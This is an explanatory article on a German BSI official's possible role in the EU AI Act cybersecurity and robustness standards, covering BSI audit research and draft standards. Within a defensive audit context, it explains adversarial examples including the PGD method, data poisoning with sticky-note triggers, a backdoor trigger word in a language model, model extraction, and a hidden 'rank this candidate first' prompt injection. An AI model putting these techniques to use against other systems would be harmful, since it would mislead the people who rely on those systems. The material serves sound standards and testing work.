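# Arndt von Twickel and the CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 standards for the EU AI Act

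## Who is Arndt von Twickel, and what is known of his part in European AI standards?

Arndt von Twickel heads the division for transport and Industry 4.0 (the German name for networked, automated manufacturing) at the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's cybersecurity authority. He joined the BSI in 2018 after a career in neuroinformatics and robotics research, and he has published on how to test and audit AI systems. How to do this became legally important with the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, which sets requirements for AI systems in sensitive uses and leaves much of the technical detail to European standards. JTC 21 drafts these standards. It is a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two of the three European standards bodies.

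No known document names von Twickel as a member of JTC 21, a delegate to it or the writer of a clause in its drafts. The available evidence is indirect. In December 2022 the German standards bodies credited him as an author of a national planning document on AI standards, and in June 2023 he showed a conference a list of bodies in which the BSI takes part, including CEN-CENELEC. This evidence does not establish whether he had a seat on the committee.

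"BSI" here always means the German office. The British Standards Institution has the same initials and also has a documented role in JTC 21. *European AI standardization and the AI Act* (Hilding and Fischer, 2024) includes it among the national bodies that run secretariats there. A "BSI" in a paper about JTC 21 may therefore be the British one.

### How the AI Act turns into standards

The AI Act follows the EU's long-standing approach to regulating products, in which legislators set the goals and standards bodies work out how to meet them. The Act sets binding requirements for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes certain uses in biometrics, employment and regulated products. These systems must have suitable robustness and cybersecurity, among other things, but the Act does not specify which tests a manufacturer should run or what error rate is acceptable.

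To fill that gap, the European Commission sends the standards bodies a formal order called a standardisation request. The first one for AI dates from May 2023 and covers ten fields, according to *AI standardisation*, a guide from Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. JTC 21 then writes the drafts. It must also consider whether existing international standards, above all those of ISO and IEC, can serve in Europe, according to *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, a page on the committee from the German standards institute, DIN. National standards bodies comment on the drafts and vote. If the Commission accepts a finished standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard with legal effect, and a provider who follows it is presumed to conform to the requirements it covers.

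Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, said at a public webinar in July 2024 that more than 1,000 experts from 25 countries were involved, 140 of them working directly in the committee. DIN and DKE, its counterpart for electrical engineering and information technology, published the slides as *Europäische KI-Normung* (2024). Experts can draft clauses, but the power to adopt them rests with the national standards bodies of about 25 countries, as Hallensleben (2025) noted in a later talk.

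### From a German comment to a European draft

Each country forms its position in a mirror committee, a national committee that follows a European one. Germany's is the joint DIN/DKE committee on artificial intelligence, NA 043-01-42 GA. DIN (2023) describes it as mirroring both JTC 21 and the corresponding international committee, SC 42. This double duty has a practical consequence. The German committee arranges its subgroups after the international committee and not after JTC 21, so its officers decide case by case which subgroup handles which European project. In July 2024 the allocation looked like this, according to DIN and DKE:

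| JTC 21 working group | Country of the convenor | Projects and the German subgroup for each |
|---|---|---|
| WG 1, strategic advice | France | Drafts no standards itself |
| WG 2, operational aspects | Luxembourg | Quality management, risk management, conformity assessment: subgroup 2 |
| WG 3, engineering aspects | United Kingdom | Data quality and bias: subgroup 3; accuracy of computer vision: subgroup 5; accuracy of language systems: a joint group on language processing |
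| WG 4, foundational and societal aspects | France | Trustworthiness framework: subgroup 4 |
| WG 5, cybersecurity | Germany | Cybersecurity: subgroup 5 |

(A convenor is the person who runs a working group. The German list covers only the projects that interested German experts most.)

Suppose an engineer at the BSI thinks the clause on manipulated training data in the draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, omits data bought from outside suppliers. The draft is at the enquiry stage, when national members comment and vote. The engineer sends a comment and a proposed wording to subgroup 5, whose cybersecurity part collects and discusses comments. The joint committee then meets to settle the German opinion, and the engineer's colleagues from industry, research and the testing companies can weaken the comment, merge it with another or drop it. The Bundesnetzagentur explains that public authorities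 take part in standardisation as interested parties alongside companies, associations and consumers, and that the work proceeds by consensus, so the BSI has to persuade the other members even if it is the national authority on the subject.

If the German mirror committee accepts the comment, it can reach JTC 21 in two ways. Delegates present the German opinion at JTC 21's plenary meetings, two or three times a year. Experts sent by the mirror committee argue the technical points in the working groups, which meet several times a year and sometimes monthly. DGUV Forum's *Normung im Bereich der künstlichen Intelligenz*, an article in the magazine of the German statutory accident insurers, describes the same arrangement from the users' perspective, with the national committee discussing the projects, voting at certain stages and sending the experts. The working group considers the German proposal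 alongside those of other countries and looks for a text that all of them can accept.

This route makes one person's influence hard to trace. An individual's comment reaches JTC 21 as Germany's, so the finished text will normally not show which engineer made it. The engineer doesn't need a committee seat to comment, because DIN lets outsiders register to read draft standards and comment on them. A BSI specialist could therefore have shaped a JTC 21 draft without ever belonging to JTC 21, and an outside reader would have no way of knowing.

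### Robustness and cybersecurity

Robustness and cybersecurity are different properties, though people often use the words interchangeably. Both terms recur in the AI Act and in von Twickel's own work. Robustness is the ability of a system to keep performing under errors, faults and changed conditions. If heavy rain blurs a car's camera image and the software reads a 30 speed-limit sign as 80, that is a failure of robustness. Suppose instead that, in clear weather, somebody puts a few small stickers on the sign, chosen so that the software reads 80 while human drivers still read 30. The error is just as dangerous to pedestrians, but it is a failure of cybersecurity because a person looked for the weakness and exploited it. Specialists call such a deliberately altered input an adversarial example.

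In von Twickel's slides *Towards Secure AI Systems* (2023), a traffic-sign classifier that he examined did far worse under a deliberate attack than in heavy rain. The two conditions also need different tests. For rain, a tester can sample many rainy pictures and count the mistakes. But an attacker searches for an input that fools the model and needs only one success, so a good average result is not very reassuring.

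As well as individual doctored inputs, the Commission wants cybersecurity measures to address data poisoning, in which an attacker adds corrupted examples to a model's training data, and attacks on the ordinary computers and networks the AI runs on. A firm can protect its computers and networks very well and still have no defence against data poisoning.

In 2024, WG 5 and German subgroup 5 handled the cybersecurity draft, while WG 4 and subgroup 4 handled the trustworthiness framework, of which robustness later became a numbered part. If that allocation held, a specialist in attacks on road-sign software would have had to follow two working groups in Europe and two subgroups in Germany. In his slides, von Twickel counted cybersecurity and robustness as part of the BSI's work, along with performance, safety and explainability, but not ethics or user acceptance.

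### What his career shows

The fullest public account of von Twickel's career is *Dr. Arndt von Twickel*, a speaker's biography from the intercharge network conference, an electric-mobility event. According to it, he researched and taught neurobiology, neuroinformatics and robotics at several institutions before 2018. He has a doctorate, and his background ranges from face recognition to evolutionary robotics. He first worked at the BSI as a technical officer and project manager on biometrics, artificial intelligence and automotive security. Since early 2023 he has led Division D 23, which deals with the cybersecurity of digital road transport and Industry 4.0. The division analyses vulnerabilities and incidents, runs technical projects on new vehicle and infrastructure technology, and develops technical guidelines and testing requirements.

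The biography mentions no standards committee. Speakers tend to list such posts, so the omission is evidence that von Twickel did not hold one. The evidence is weak, because the biography was written for people in the charging business and because "technical guidelines and testing requirements" is already close to what a standards expert does. However, the BSI's guidelines are its own publications, and drafting one is different from drafting a European standard.

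DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* surveys existing standards, identifies where new ones are needed and recommends action to German, European and international bodies. Von Twickel is not among the 185 authors and 88 other participants thanked in the first edition (2020), although he had been at the BSI for two years; the BSI's authors were Daniel Loevenich and Fabian Petsch. The second edition (2022) lists him as an author. Work on it started in January 2022, so he contributed mostly or wholly before his move to the transport division.

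More than 570 experts in nine working groups worked on the roadmap's second edition. Von Twickel would have fitted into any of the three groups on security, testing and certification, and mobility, but the author list is alphabetical and does not link anyone to a group or chapter, so it does not show what he contributed. It also includes six other people from the BSI: Loevenich and Petsch again, Roland Kirsch, Johannes Stürenburg, Kristina Unverricht and Steffen Waurick. His entry proves that he took part in German planning for AI standards, but not that he belonged to the mirror committee, let alone JTC 21, because the roadmap was a separate project with its own working groups.

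On 7 June 2023 von Twickel spoke in Brussels at a conference on AI and cybersecurity held by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The title of his talk included the words "Approach and Role of the German BSI". Near the end he showed a slide listing the working groups in which the BSI takes part. The national groups include the DIN/DKE roadmap and a joint group with the association of the German TÜV testing companies. The international ones include CEN-CENELEC, ISO, an ENISA working group on AI, and the group on securing artificial intelligence at ETSI, the third European standards body alongside CEN and CENELEC.

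The talk is good evidence about the BSI, because a division head was speaking for the office at an official event. It shows very little about von Twickel, because the list gives organisations and no names. It also doesn't establish that the BSI was in JTC 21. The entry reads only "CEN-CENELEC", and those two bodies have other committees that would interest a cybersecurity office. DIN's *Jahresbericht 2025*, the annual report of its information technology committee, mentions JTC 13 for cybersecurity and data protection and another committee for personal identification and electronic signatures. The entry most likely refers to JTC 21, since the talk was about AI, but this is not certain.

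Von Twickel told the conference that the BSI wanted to use the results of its projects to contribute to standardisation, and that he hoped the vehicle tests then under way would serve as a blueprint for standards. His slides include this intention, but there is no record that he or a colleague later contributed a particular result to a particular draft.

The absence of von Twickel's name from public documents on JTC 21 is good evidence that he did not run a working group or chair the German committee, but weak evidence that he never sat in one. The documents name JTC 21's officers and hardly anyone else, although 140 people were working in the committee in mid-2024. DIN's annual report omits even the contact details of its committee chairs, which readers have to request from the office. An ordinary expert from a government agency could attend for years without appearing in any public record.

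### The Germans whom the documents do name

The record is clear for several other people. Hallensleben, of the German electrical engineering association VDE, chaired JTC 21. Peter Deussen of Microsoft Deutschland chaired the German mirror committee in July 2024. Susanne Kuch of the national accreditation body spoke at the same webinar for the testing industry and was the project editor of the international standard ISO/IEC 42006.

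Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug is the central figure on cybersecurity and the German with a documented part in the AI Act's cybersecurity standard. She works at neurocat, a German company specialising in the security and robustness of AI, and convenes WG 5 with a fellowship from StandICT.eu, an EU-funded programme that pays European experts for standards work. In StandICT.eu's *Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug*, she says she also leads the cybersecurity part of German subgroup 5 and gathers its comments on prEN 18282. The imaginary BSI engineer's comment would therefore have reached her first in Germany and again in Europe. She also reports contributing to the related drafts on quality management, risk management, accuracy and robustness.

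Loevenich and Petsch, also of the BSI, are authors of both editions of the roadmap, while von Twickel is an author of only the second. Their authorship does not place them in JTC 21 either. But it does show that others at the BSI work on AI standards, so when a source reports a BSI position on the subject without a name, von Twickel is only one of several people who might have framed it.

The dates make a direct link to the cybersecurity group even less likely. DIN's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21/WG 5* describes the group's task as exploring how to meet the specific standardisation needs of AI systems in cybersecurity, which suggests that its work was at an early stage. On 2 May 2024, Hilding and Fischer, who work for the Danish standards body that provides the committee's secretariat, still marked the group "NEW" on their chart and gave no convenor. By then, von Twickel had led the transport division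 for more than a year. His Brussels slide was eleven months older than the chart, so its "CEN-CENELEC" probably did not refer to WG 5.

His new post would not necessarily have kept him away from the group. At the July 2024 webinar, Seyerlein-Klug complained that too few experts, and too few Germans in particular, were writing text for it. She wanted people who knew both AI and cybersecurity, and regretted that CEN and CENELEC had no groups combining the two for individual industries. As head of a division that tests the AI in cars, von Twickel would have been an obvious person to ask. No published source records whether anyone asked him or whether he sent someone else.

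## What did von Twickel propose for testing AI systems?

Von Twickel and his co-authors wanted to write general requirements for AI systems, try them on particular applications, and revise them before turning them into standards. They set this out in two white papers with the main title *Towards Auditable AI Systems*, which grew out of workshops that the BSI held with the TÜV association and Fraunhofer HHI, a research institute in Berlin. The first paper (Berghoff, Biggio et al., 2021) reviewed what an auditor could check with the methods of the time. The second (Berghoff, Böddinghaus et al., 2022) proposed a chart for tracking progress.

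Each paper lists three contacts, one from each organisation, and von Twickel is the contact for the BSI. He probably had a leading role in the work, but the papers list 22 and 21 authors alphabetically and don't show who wrote which passage. The slides from his June 2023 talk in Brussels are a better guide to his own views, because he presented them alone. They include the chart and a short version of the papers' main argument.

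### Why neural networks need different tests

An ordinary program might brake whenever the car ahead is closer than 20 metres. A tester can read this rule in the code, try distances of 19, 20 and 21 metres, and be fairly sure how the program behaves at all other distances. On his slides, von Twickel gave three properties of neural networks that rule out this approach: huge input spaces, opaque workings and dependence on training data.

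Testers can try only a tiny fraction of a neural network's possible inputs. Even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, and if each value can take 256 levels, the number of possible pictures has about 7,400 digits. A correct answer on one picture also doesn't guarantee a correct answer on a nearly identical one, because a change too small for a person to notice can change the result. Berghoff and colleagues suggested in 2021 that large input spaces make this problem worse, since they contain more short paths from an input the network handles correctly to one it gets wrong.

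Reading the network instead of testing it doesn't help much. Networks often have more than 100 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts automatically, and an auditor could read every one without finding the rule the network uses to recognise stop signs. This makes it hard to tell when a network gives correct answers for the wrong reason. The 2021 paper describes one network that recognised horses by the copyright tags on the photographs, and another that picked out pneumonia X-rays by the label "portable". Such a network will pass a test if the test pictures have the same tags.

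An attacker can plant such a fault by data poisoning. In an example from the BSI's web page *Automated driving as an AI application area*, the attacker adds mislabelled pictures of traffic signs with yellow sticky notes on them to the training data. The trained network reads ordinary signs correctly but misreads signs with a note, so an auditor who tests it only on ordinary pictures will find nothing wrong.

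Von Twickel wanted auditors to examine an AI system's whole life cycle, not just the finished product. The 2021 paper divides the cycle into planning, data, training, evaluation and operation. A developer who saves money by using someone else's data or a pre-trained network may import a hidden fault before doing any training. During operation, attackers can use adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool the network. Keeping the network secret is not enough to stop them, because an attacker can often build a substitute, find an input that fools it, and use the same input on the original. Conditions also change after the sale, and if the manufacturer retrains the network to keep up, the auditor's verdict applies to a version that is no longer in use.

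Mathematical proof would avoid the problem of sampling, and von Twickel and his co-authors discussed it at some length in 2021. One technique encloses all the permitted variations of a picture in a geometric shape, calculates how each layer of the network changes that shape, and checks that every point of the result still gives the right answer. At the time, full guarantees were possible only for small and medium-sized networks. They also applied to one picture at a time, so they did not cover the new pictures a car's camera would take on the road.

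Even adversarial training, one of the most promising defences, has limits. Developers add adversarial examples to the training data, but this protects only against the kinds of attack they include and can make the network worse on normal inputs. The authors therefore advised developers to simplify the problem where they could by narrowing the task and using a smaller model, and accepted that some uses might have to do without AI. For cases that existing audit methods did not cover, they recommended a structured argument, in which the developer states a claim such as "this system is safe", sets out the evidence, and explains how it supports the claim. Assessors should then look for reasons why the claim might be false.

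### The Certification Readiness Matrix

The Certification Readiness Matrix, a chart in the 2022 paper, shows how well auditors can check each property of an AI system at each stage. The rows are the phases of the system's life cycle and its place in an organisation, a use case and the physical world. The columns are security, safety, performance, robustness, interpretability, traceability (whether someone can reconstruct how the developers built and ran the system) and risk management. The matrix leaves out bias, data privacy and human oversight, which the AI Act also covers, because it was meant to cover technical properties that an auditor could assess objectively.

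Each cell has a score from 0 (no auditability) to 10 (full auditability). The score rates the state of auditing, not the quality of any product. If auditors have no good way to confirm that a network is robust, the robustness cells get a low score, even though the network might be very robust.

Berghoff and colleagues filled in the matrix from ten talks at an October 2021 workshop, whose subjects included automated driving, a skin-cancer app and biometric identification. They scored each application separately, then used the highest score for each cell. For example, if the skin-cancer app scored 7 for how well auditors could trace its training data and a car scored 3, the combined matrix would show 7. The matrix therefore shows the best practice presented in the talks, and a typical manufacturer may be well behind it.

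Traceability, risk management and some parts of performance were rated highest, since auditors can adapt methods they already use for other software. Security, safety, robustness and interpretability needed the most work, and the authors thought breakthroughs that would allow full auditability were unlikely in the near future. According to the talks, TÜV Austria's catalogue for certifying AI covered only low-risk applications that had learned from labelled examples, and a biometric system with a very low measured rate of letting in the wrong people could still admit someone who used an adversarial example. Existing certification schemes didn't fully address this weakness.

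The scores are weak evidence. The authors assigned them by intuition, without written criteria, and warned readers not to make too much of them. They designed the matrix after the workshop, so the speakers could not address its cells, and they withheld the scores for individual applications to avoid misunderstandings. The ranking of the columns is more believable than the numbers, because taking the best score for each cell favours high results, yet four of the seven columns still scored badly. The authors planned to have proper scoring criteria within a year. Thirteen months later, von Twickel's slides still used the 2022 version and included no criteria, although he suggested comparing several matrices to show differences between applications and progress over time.

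### From particular applications to general rules

In 2022 the authors expected the AI Act to apply within two to three years and wanted audit methods ready by then. According to von Twickel's slides, the BSI planned to do this by writing guidance for particular fields, such as healthcare, finance, mobility and large language models, and using the experience to improve a general catalogue of requirements and a general set of testing tools. Both would be modular, so that an auditor could pick the parts that suit a given product. The results would then go into standards, regulation and advice.

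The plan is to test specific AI systems against a catalogue of general requirements, revise the catalogue based on what testers learn, and repeat. For example, a general requirement might be that a system keeps working in bad conditions. Testers of a car would try rain and fog, while testers of a face-recognition gate would try poor lighting and people wearing scarves. If neither group could agree on a verdict until somebody defined "bad", the catalogue would gain an instruction to define it before testing starts.

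Silke Bargstädt-Franke, then head of the BSI department for cybersecurity in digitalisation, argued for this approach in eeNews Europe's *R&D project develops security guidelines for AI applications in cars*. She said that "testing standards cannot be developed on paper" and that the BSI needed partners from industry to discover the practical problems. The drawback is the time it takes. JTC 21 has to write standards that serve both recruitment software and medical devices, on a timetable that depends on the law, and it can't wait for someone to try out every requirement in every field.

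### The traffic-sign audit

The BSI first tried the approach on cars, in a year-long project called AIMobilityAuditPrep with ZF, a large supplier of car parts, and TÜViT, a testing company that specialises in IT security. The trade news site B2B Cyber Security quotes von Twickel on the collaboration and describes him as a project manager at the BSI. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues) presents the results. It lists von Twickel as one of eight authors but credits the main contribution to Thora Markert of TÜViT and Fabian Woitschek of ZF.

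The team wrote 50 requirements, many of them adapted from ISO 26262, the main standard on the functional safety of road vehicles, which was not written for neural networks. For example, ISO 26262 recommends comparing the finished system with the design. Because nobody can read a design from a neural network, the adapted version requires an explanation of the network's decisions that would make a comparison possible. The team also rated the requirements by the four risk levels of ISO 26262 so that an auditor could select those relevant to a given function.

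To try some of them out, Alagarswamy and colleagues compared ten uses of AI in cars, including collision avoidance, lane keeping and driver monitoring. They chose an assistant that shows the driver the current traffic signs. It matters little for safety because it doesn't control the car, but it needed few resources and was easy to attack and audit. The BSI also had experience with it. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021), which von Twickel co-wrote, had already used traffic signs to work out methods for testing robustness.

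The team trained a standard image-recognition network, ResNet-18, on a public collection of German traffic signs of 43 types. Under normal conditions it was more than 99% accurate. For each requirement, the auditor would first fill in any missing values and justify them, then describe the test, and then give a verdict of pass or fail. The three requirements in the demonstration led to four verdicts:

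| Requirement | Condition for passing | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | Over 90% accuracy in heavy rain | 2,031 of 2,580 correct (78.72%) | Failed |
| The same requirement | Over 90% accuracy under a PGD attack | 552 of 2,580 correct (21.40%) | Failed |
| Training, test and evaluation data are independent | Evidence of separate datasets | Code splits the data into three sets with no overlap | Passed |
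| The network's decisions are explained | Decisions depend on the sign's figure, colour or shape | Heat maps highlight the centre of the picture | Passed |

PGD (projected gradient descent) is a standard method of making adversarial examples. The attacker needs access to the inside of the network, or to a good copy of it. For each pixel, a program calculates whether making it slightly brighter or darker would push the network towards a wrong answer, then makes all these changes at once. It repeats the calculation on the altered picture. If a pixel's brightness differs from the original by more than a fixed limit, the program pulls it back to the limit, which is the "projected" part of the name. After a number of rounds, the combined changes cause the network to make an error.

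The attack in this test could change each pixel by up to 0.3. On the usual scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), that is almost a third of the range, which a person would probably notice. A stricter limit would weaken the attack and raise the accuracy, so the 21.40% figure applies only to this network under an attack of this strength.

The 90% threshold was also a choice. The network could have passed the rain test at 75%. The authors reasoned that heavy rain is common in Germany and that a driver could still rely on an assistant that was right nine times out of ten. They stressed that the figure was only an example and that specialists would have to justify the threshold for a real product. A car that brakes by itself would presumably need a much higher threshold.

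A system can meet a sensible threshold on average and still fail seriously in some cases. The 2,580 test pictures probably included 60 of each of the 43 types of sign, since 60 times 43 is 2,580. In that case, the network could have misread every picture of four types, including stop and give-way signs, and still have passed with 90.7%. The 2021 white paper similarly warns that skin-cancer detection may work well on average and much worse for Black patients. A separate minimum for each type of sign would deal with this, but whoever writes the standard would have more decisions to make.

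The test conditions need as much care as the threshold. The rain was a computer effect added to existing pictures, and the authors said specialists would have to judge whether the drops were realistic. The attack was also digital and altered the image file directly. Someone who wants to fool passing cars is more likely to put a sticker on the sign, and the authors considered it more important to test for such physical attacks.

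The two passes provide limited reassurance. Separate datasets can still contain nearly identical pictures, such as frames from one video of the same sign, which makes the test too easy. The paper warns against this, and on his slide about the check, von Twickel wrote only that the datasets "appear independent". The heat maps are unsurprising because the network received pictures already cropped to the sign, so the centre was likely to matter most. The same network was wrong on almost four out of five pictures under the PGD attack, so concentrating on the right part of a picture evidently doesn't protect a network from attack.

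The audit was a small demonstration and is now old. It covered three of the 50 requirements and tested a network that the team had built for the purpose. The team did not train the network on altered copies of the pictures, a common way to prepare a network for bad conditions, so a commercial system might have done better in the rain. The results show that an auditor can turn a vague requirement into a test with a clear verdict, but they are not evidence of how safe the cars on sale in 2023 were.

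### The vehicle guideline and the A5 criteria

A second project, AIMobilityAudit, was to run until September 2024 with the same partners. Von Twickel told the Brussels conference that it would examine more complex systems, including industrial ones, and test how well existing defences work. He said it would also produce a technical guideline for vehicle homologation, the official approval of a vehicle type before it goes on sale.

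In January 2025 the BSI submitted its *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025) to GRVA, the United Nations working party that prepares international rules on automated and connected vehicles. The guideline's timing and subject fit the plan from Brussels, so it is probably a result of the project. The title suggests a procedure for working out requirements rather than a fixed list, which would make sense after an audit in which so much depended on the choice of threshold and conditions. The agenda in GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles* lists the guideline under AI in vehicles, where the members were to continue exchanging views, so the listing does not mean that they adopted it.

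The submission went to GRVA, a UN group, rather than to JTC 21. Article 2 of the AI Act leaves most of the requirements for AI in cars to the EU's vehicle legislation, so GRVA was the natural place for this work. The methods could still be useful to JTC 21, but the submission is not evidence that they reached the committee.

In July 2026 the BSI published a draft of a more general scheme, A5 (AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture), and invited comments until 31 August. According to *A5* (2026), an announcement by the security consultancy usd, the first criteria form a basic module that applies to any AI technology and any use. This resembles the modular catalogue that von Twickel described in 2023. However, A5 also has sources outside the vehicle projects, since its audit method comes from C5, an earlier BSI scheme, and ISAE 3000, an international auditing standard.

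The UN record of the guideline lists the BSI as its source and names no individual, and usd's announcement of A5 does not mention von Twickel either, though such notices seldom list authors. His link to the guideline is stronger than his link to A5, because he had announced the guideline as a goal of the project and was already leading the BSI's transport division.

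## What do the draft standards on cybersecurity and robustness require, and how far have they got?

The traffic-sign network in the BSI's audit failed both in simulated rain and under attack. Article 15 of the AI Act covers these two kinds of failure in separate paragraphs. It requires every high-risk AI system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout its life, but it sets no numerical thresholds.

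The provider must state the system's level of accuracy and the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. For robustness, the system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or in its surroundings. The Act mentions backups and fail-safe plans as possible solutions. It also requires providers to deal with feedback loops in systems that keep learning after they go on sale. For example, recruitment software that learns from the people it helped to hire could treat the traits it first selected for as signs of a good employee.

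Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, requires the system to withstand attempts by outsiders to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. The paragraph lists five problems specific to AI: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Where appropriate, the provider's measures should prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control them.

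The European Commission's current standardisation request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), treats accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate areas but requires the standards to fit together. Where applicable, the standards must include test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". They must also reflect the state of the art, which the Commission defines as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest experimental research. The mathematical proofs that von Twickel and his co-authors discussed in 2021 would probably not have met this definition at the time, because they did not yet work for large networks.

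### The cybersecurity draft

The draft standard on cybersecurity is prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, which is about 55 pages long and went to enquiry on 7 May 2026. A free sample contains the table of contents, the introduction, the scope and many of the definitions. DIN sells the full draft in English from €149.80 (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). Only the headings of clauses 5 to 12, which contain the requirements, are public, but they are detailed enough to show the order of the work.

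A provider of recruitment software, for example, would start by establishing what the software is for, where it runs and which assets need protection (clause 6). A binding annex covers the assets specific to AI. The provider would then identify vulnerabilities, such as training data that too many people can edit (clause 7), and threats that could exploit them, such as a rejected applicant with a grudge (clause 8). Next, it would decide which risks are relevant and which are acceptable (clause 9), choose measures (clause 10), test the system (clause 11) and document the whole process (clause 12).

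The draft's results feed into the provider's overall risk management system rather than a separate one. Another JTC 21 draft, prEN 18228, covers overall risk management and was still under development in July 2026, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

Clause 10 is the core of prEN 18282. It takes the five problems from Article 15(5) and gives each one a subclause for each of the five kinds of measure, which makes 25 in all. The definitions in the table are shortened from the draft, while the examples are only illustrations:

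| Problem | Meaning | Possible example in recruitment software |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | An attacker manipulates the data that the model learns from or looks up | Someone adds fake records of excellent employees who all went to one university |
| Model poisoning | An attacker manipulates the model itself or a pre-trained component | The provider downloads a free language model in which a hidden trigger word raises any applicant's score |
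| Adversarial attacks or model evasion | An attacker makes the model behave wrongly on particular inputs | An applicant changes a few unimportant words and moves from the bottom of the list to the top |
| Confidentiality attacks | An attacker extracts information about the training data or the model | A competitor submits thousands of CVs, records the scores and builds a copy of the model |
| Model flaws | The model has an exploitable weakness in its design, settings or implementation | The model gives a high score to any CV that is too long for it to process |

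To prevent data poisoning, the provider might accept records only from sources it can check. To detect it, the provider could look for suspicious groups of records. It might respond by taking the model out of use, and could resolve the problem by deleting the false records and retraining. The draft defines "control", the least obvious of the five terms, as limiting, containing or managing the consequences over time, so having a person review every rejection might count.

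Following the wording of Article 15(5) makes it easier to match the draft to the law, which the Commission requires every harmonised standard to do in an annex. But the legal list is an awkward basis for an engineering document because it mixes one kind of weakness, model flaws, with four kinds of attack. Generative AI also fits the list poorly, and the draft gives it an extra subclause of about a page, without the division into five kinds of measure. The definitions include prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a system's input. An applicant could, for example, write "rank this candidate first" in white letters on a white background.

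The draft leaves out conventional IT security. If an attacker steals an administrator's password and uses it to alter the recruitment model, prEN 18282 covers the alteration, which is model poisoning, but not password security. An earlier project entry from DIN had already limited the work to cybersecurity specific to AI.

The Commission wants the cybersecurity standards to cover every element of Article 15(5), whose general duty is not limited to weaknesses specific to AI. According to its introduction, providers should use the draft with other harmonised standards, but its list of documents that they must also apply is empty. The draft therefore probably can't satisfy all of Article 15(5) alone. The annex on its relationship to the AI Act should show which parts the draft is meant to cover, but only the annex's title is public.

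If a technique is "not reasonably attainable", providers can use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible because even adversarial training protects only against the kinds of attack that developers include. However, a provider could also use it to avoid an expensive measure. The Commission's request provides for conformity assessment either by the provider itself or with an outside body, and a provider that assesses itself would be judging its own justification.

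The clause on testing is about three pages long. Its headings cover poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, exploitation of the model, and red-team testing, in which testers act as attackers. One heading concerns "life cycle triggers", presumably events such as retraining that make a new test necessary. Another concerns assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, which can decide the result. For example, the attack in the traffic-sign audit needed access to the network's internals or a good copy of the network, and an attacker with neither might have done much less damage.

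The subclause on acceptance criteria and the next clause both start on page 39, so the subclause can only be a few lines long. That is too short to give pass marks for different kinds of system, so it probably has no equivalent of the audit's 90% threshold. More likely, providers have to set their own criteria and justify them, as the auditors did. According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure achieves its goal, but it is impossible to tell how strict they are without the text of the clauses.

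Leaving out the numbers would fit the approach recommended in Galisai (2026), a white paper from Sapienza University of Rome. Under that approach, general standards set out processes and the form of the evidence, and sector profiles add thresholds and acceptance criteria. Von Twickel's approach is similar, except that he wanted to try out the requirements in particular fields first.

### The robustness standard

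Work on robustness is much further behind. JTC 21 originally planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in prEN 18229-2, the second part of its trustworthiness framework. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a catalogue entry from the Serbian standards institute, describes high-level requirements and a method for adapting them to particular users, fields or applications. The comment period on this joint draft, which came before the enquiry stage, ended on 6 January 2026. The next step was due in May, but the ISS entry lists no enquiry.

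By July, the Luxembourg data sheet used the number prEN 18229-2 for a draft on transparency. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, robustness became a separate project, Part 5, on 4 August 2026, and accuracy became Part 4 the same day. DIN lists no draft for either.

DIN's entry for Part 2 seems to contradict this, because it still has "Accuracy and robustness" in the title and lists a draft edition dated January 2027. But its abstract describes a document on transparency, as does StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The entry also has the same work-item number as DIN's earlier entry for the joint draft, so the title is probably left over from before the change. If so, the January edition is about transparency, and the joint draft on accuracy and robustness never reached enquiry.

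JTC 21 has not publicly explained why it separated robustness from accuracy, but it has split other parts of the framework too. Part 1 once covered logging, transparency and human oversight, according to ISS. In March 2026 ISS still showed transparency and human oversight together in Part 3, and by July each had its own part. The five parts now correspond to five of the separate areas in the Commission's request, which could explain the split. Another possible reason is that a finished text no longer has to wait for a difficult one. Logging went to enquiry in May, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, and the German enquiry on human oversight ran from August to October, according to DIN.

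No text of the robustness requirements is public. The Commission's request specifies only that they must cover every element of Article 15(4), including errors, faults, backup solutions and feedback loops. JTC 21 can build on the joint draft and the comments on it. It could also use the ISO/IEC 24029 series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, but the Commission allows the use of international standards only where they are compatible with the AI Act.

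Despite these changes, WG 4 and German subgroup 4 are still responsible for robustness, and WG 5 and subgroup 5 for cybersecurity, as in 2024.

### Delays and current state

In its annual report for 2025, DIN attributed the delay to continuing difficulties in reaching consensus on the AI Act standards, but it didn't explain what the experts disagreed about. Controversy alone doesn't fully explain the delay, because in the same report DIN described good progress on the digital product passport despite controversial discussions. When the Commission extended the deadline in June 2025, it gave another reason, that the subject was technically complex and new.

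That extension gave CEN and CENELEC only ten more weeks. The new request, M/613, legally repeals and replaces the original, M/593, although CEN-CENELEC calls it an amendment. CEN-CENELEC also stresses that public authorities should take part at every stage, partly to avoid objections once the standards are finished. That gives an office like the BSI a good reason to get involved, but it doesn't show that the BSI did so.

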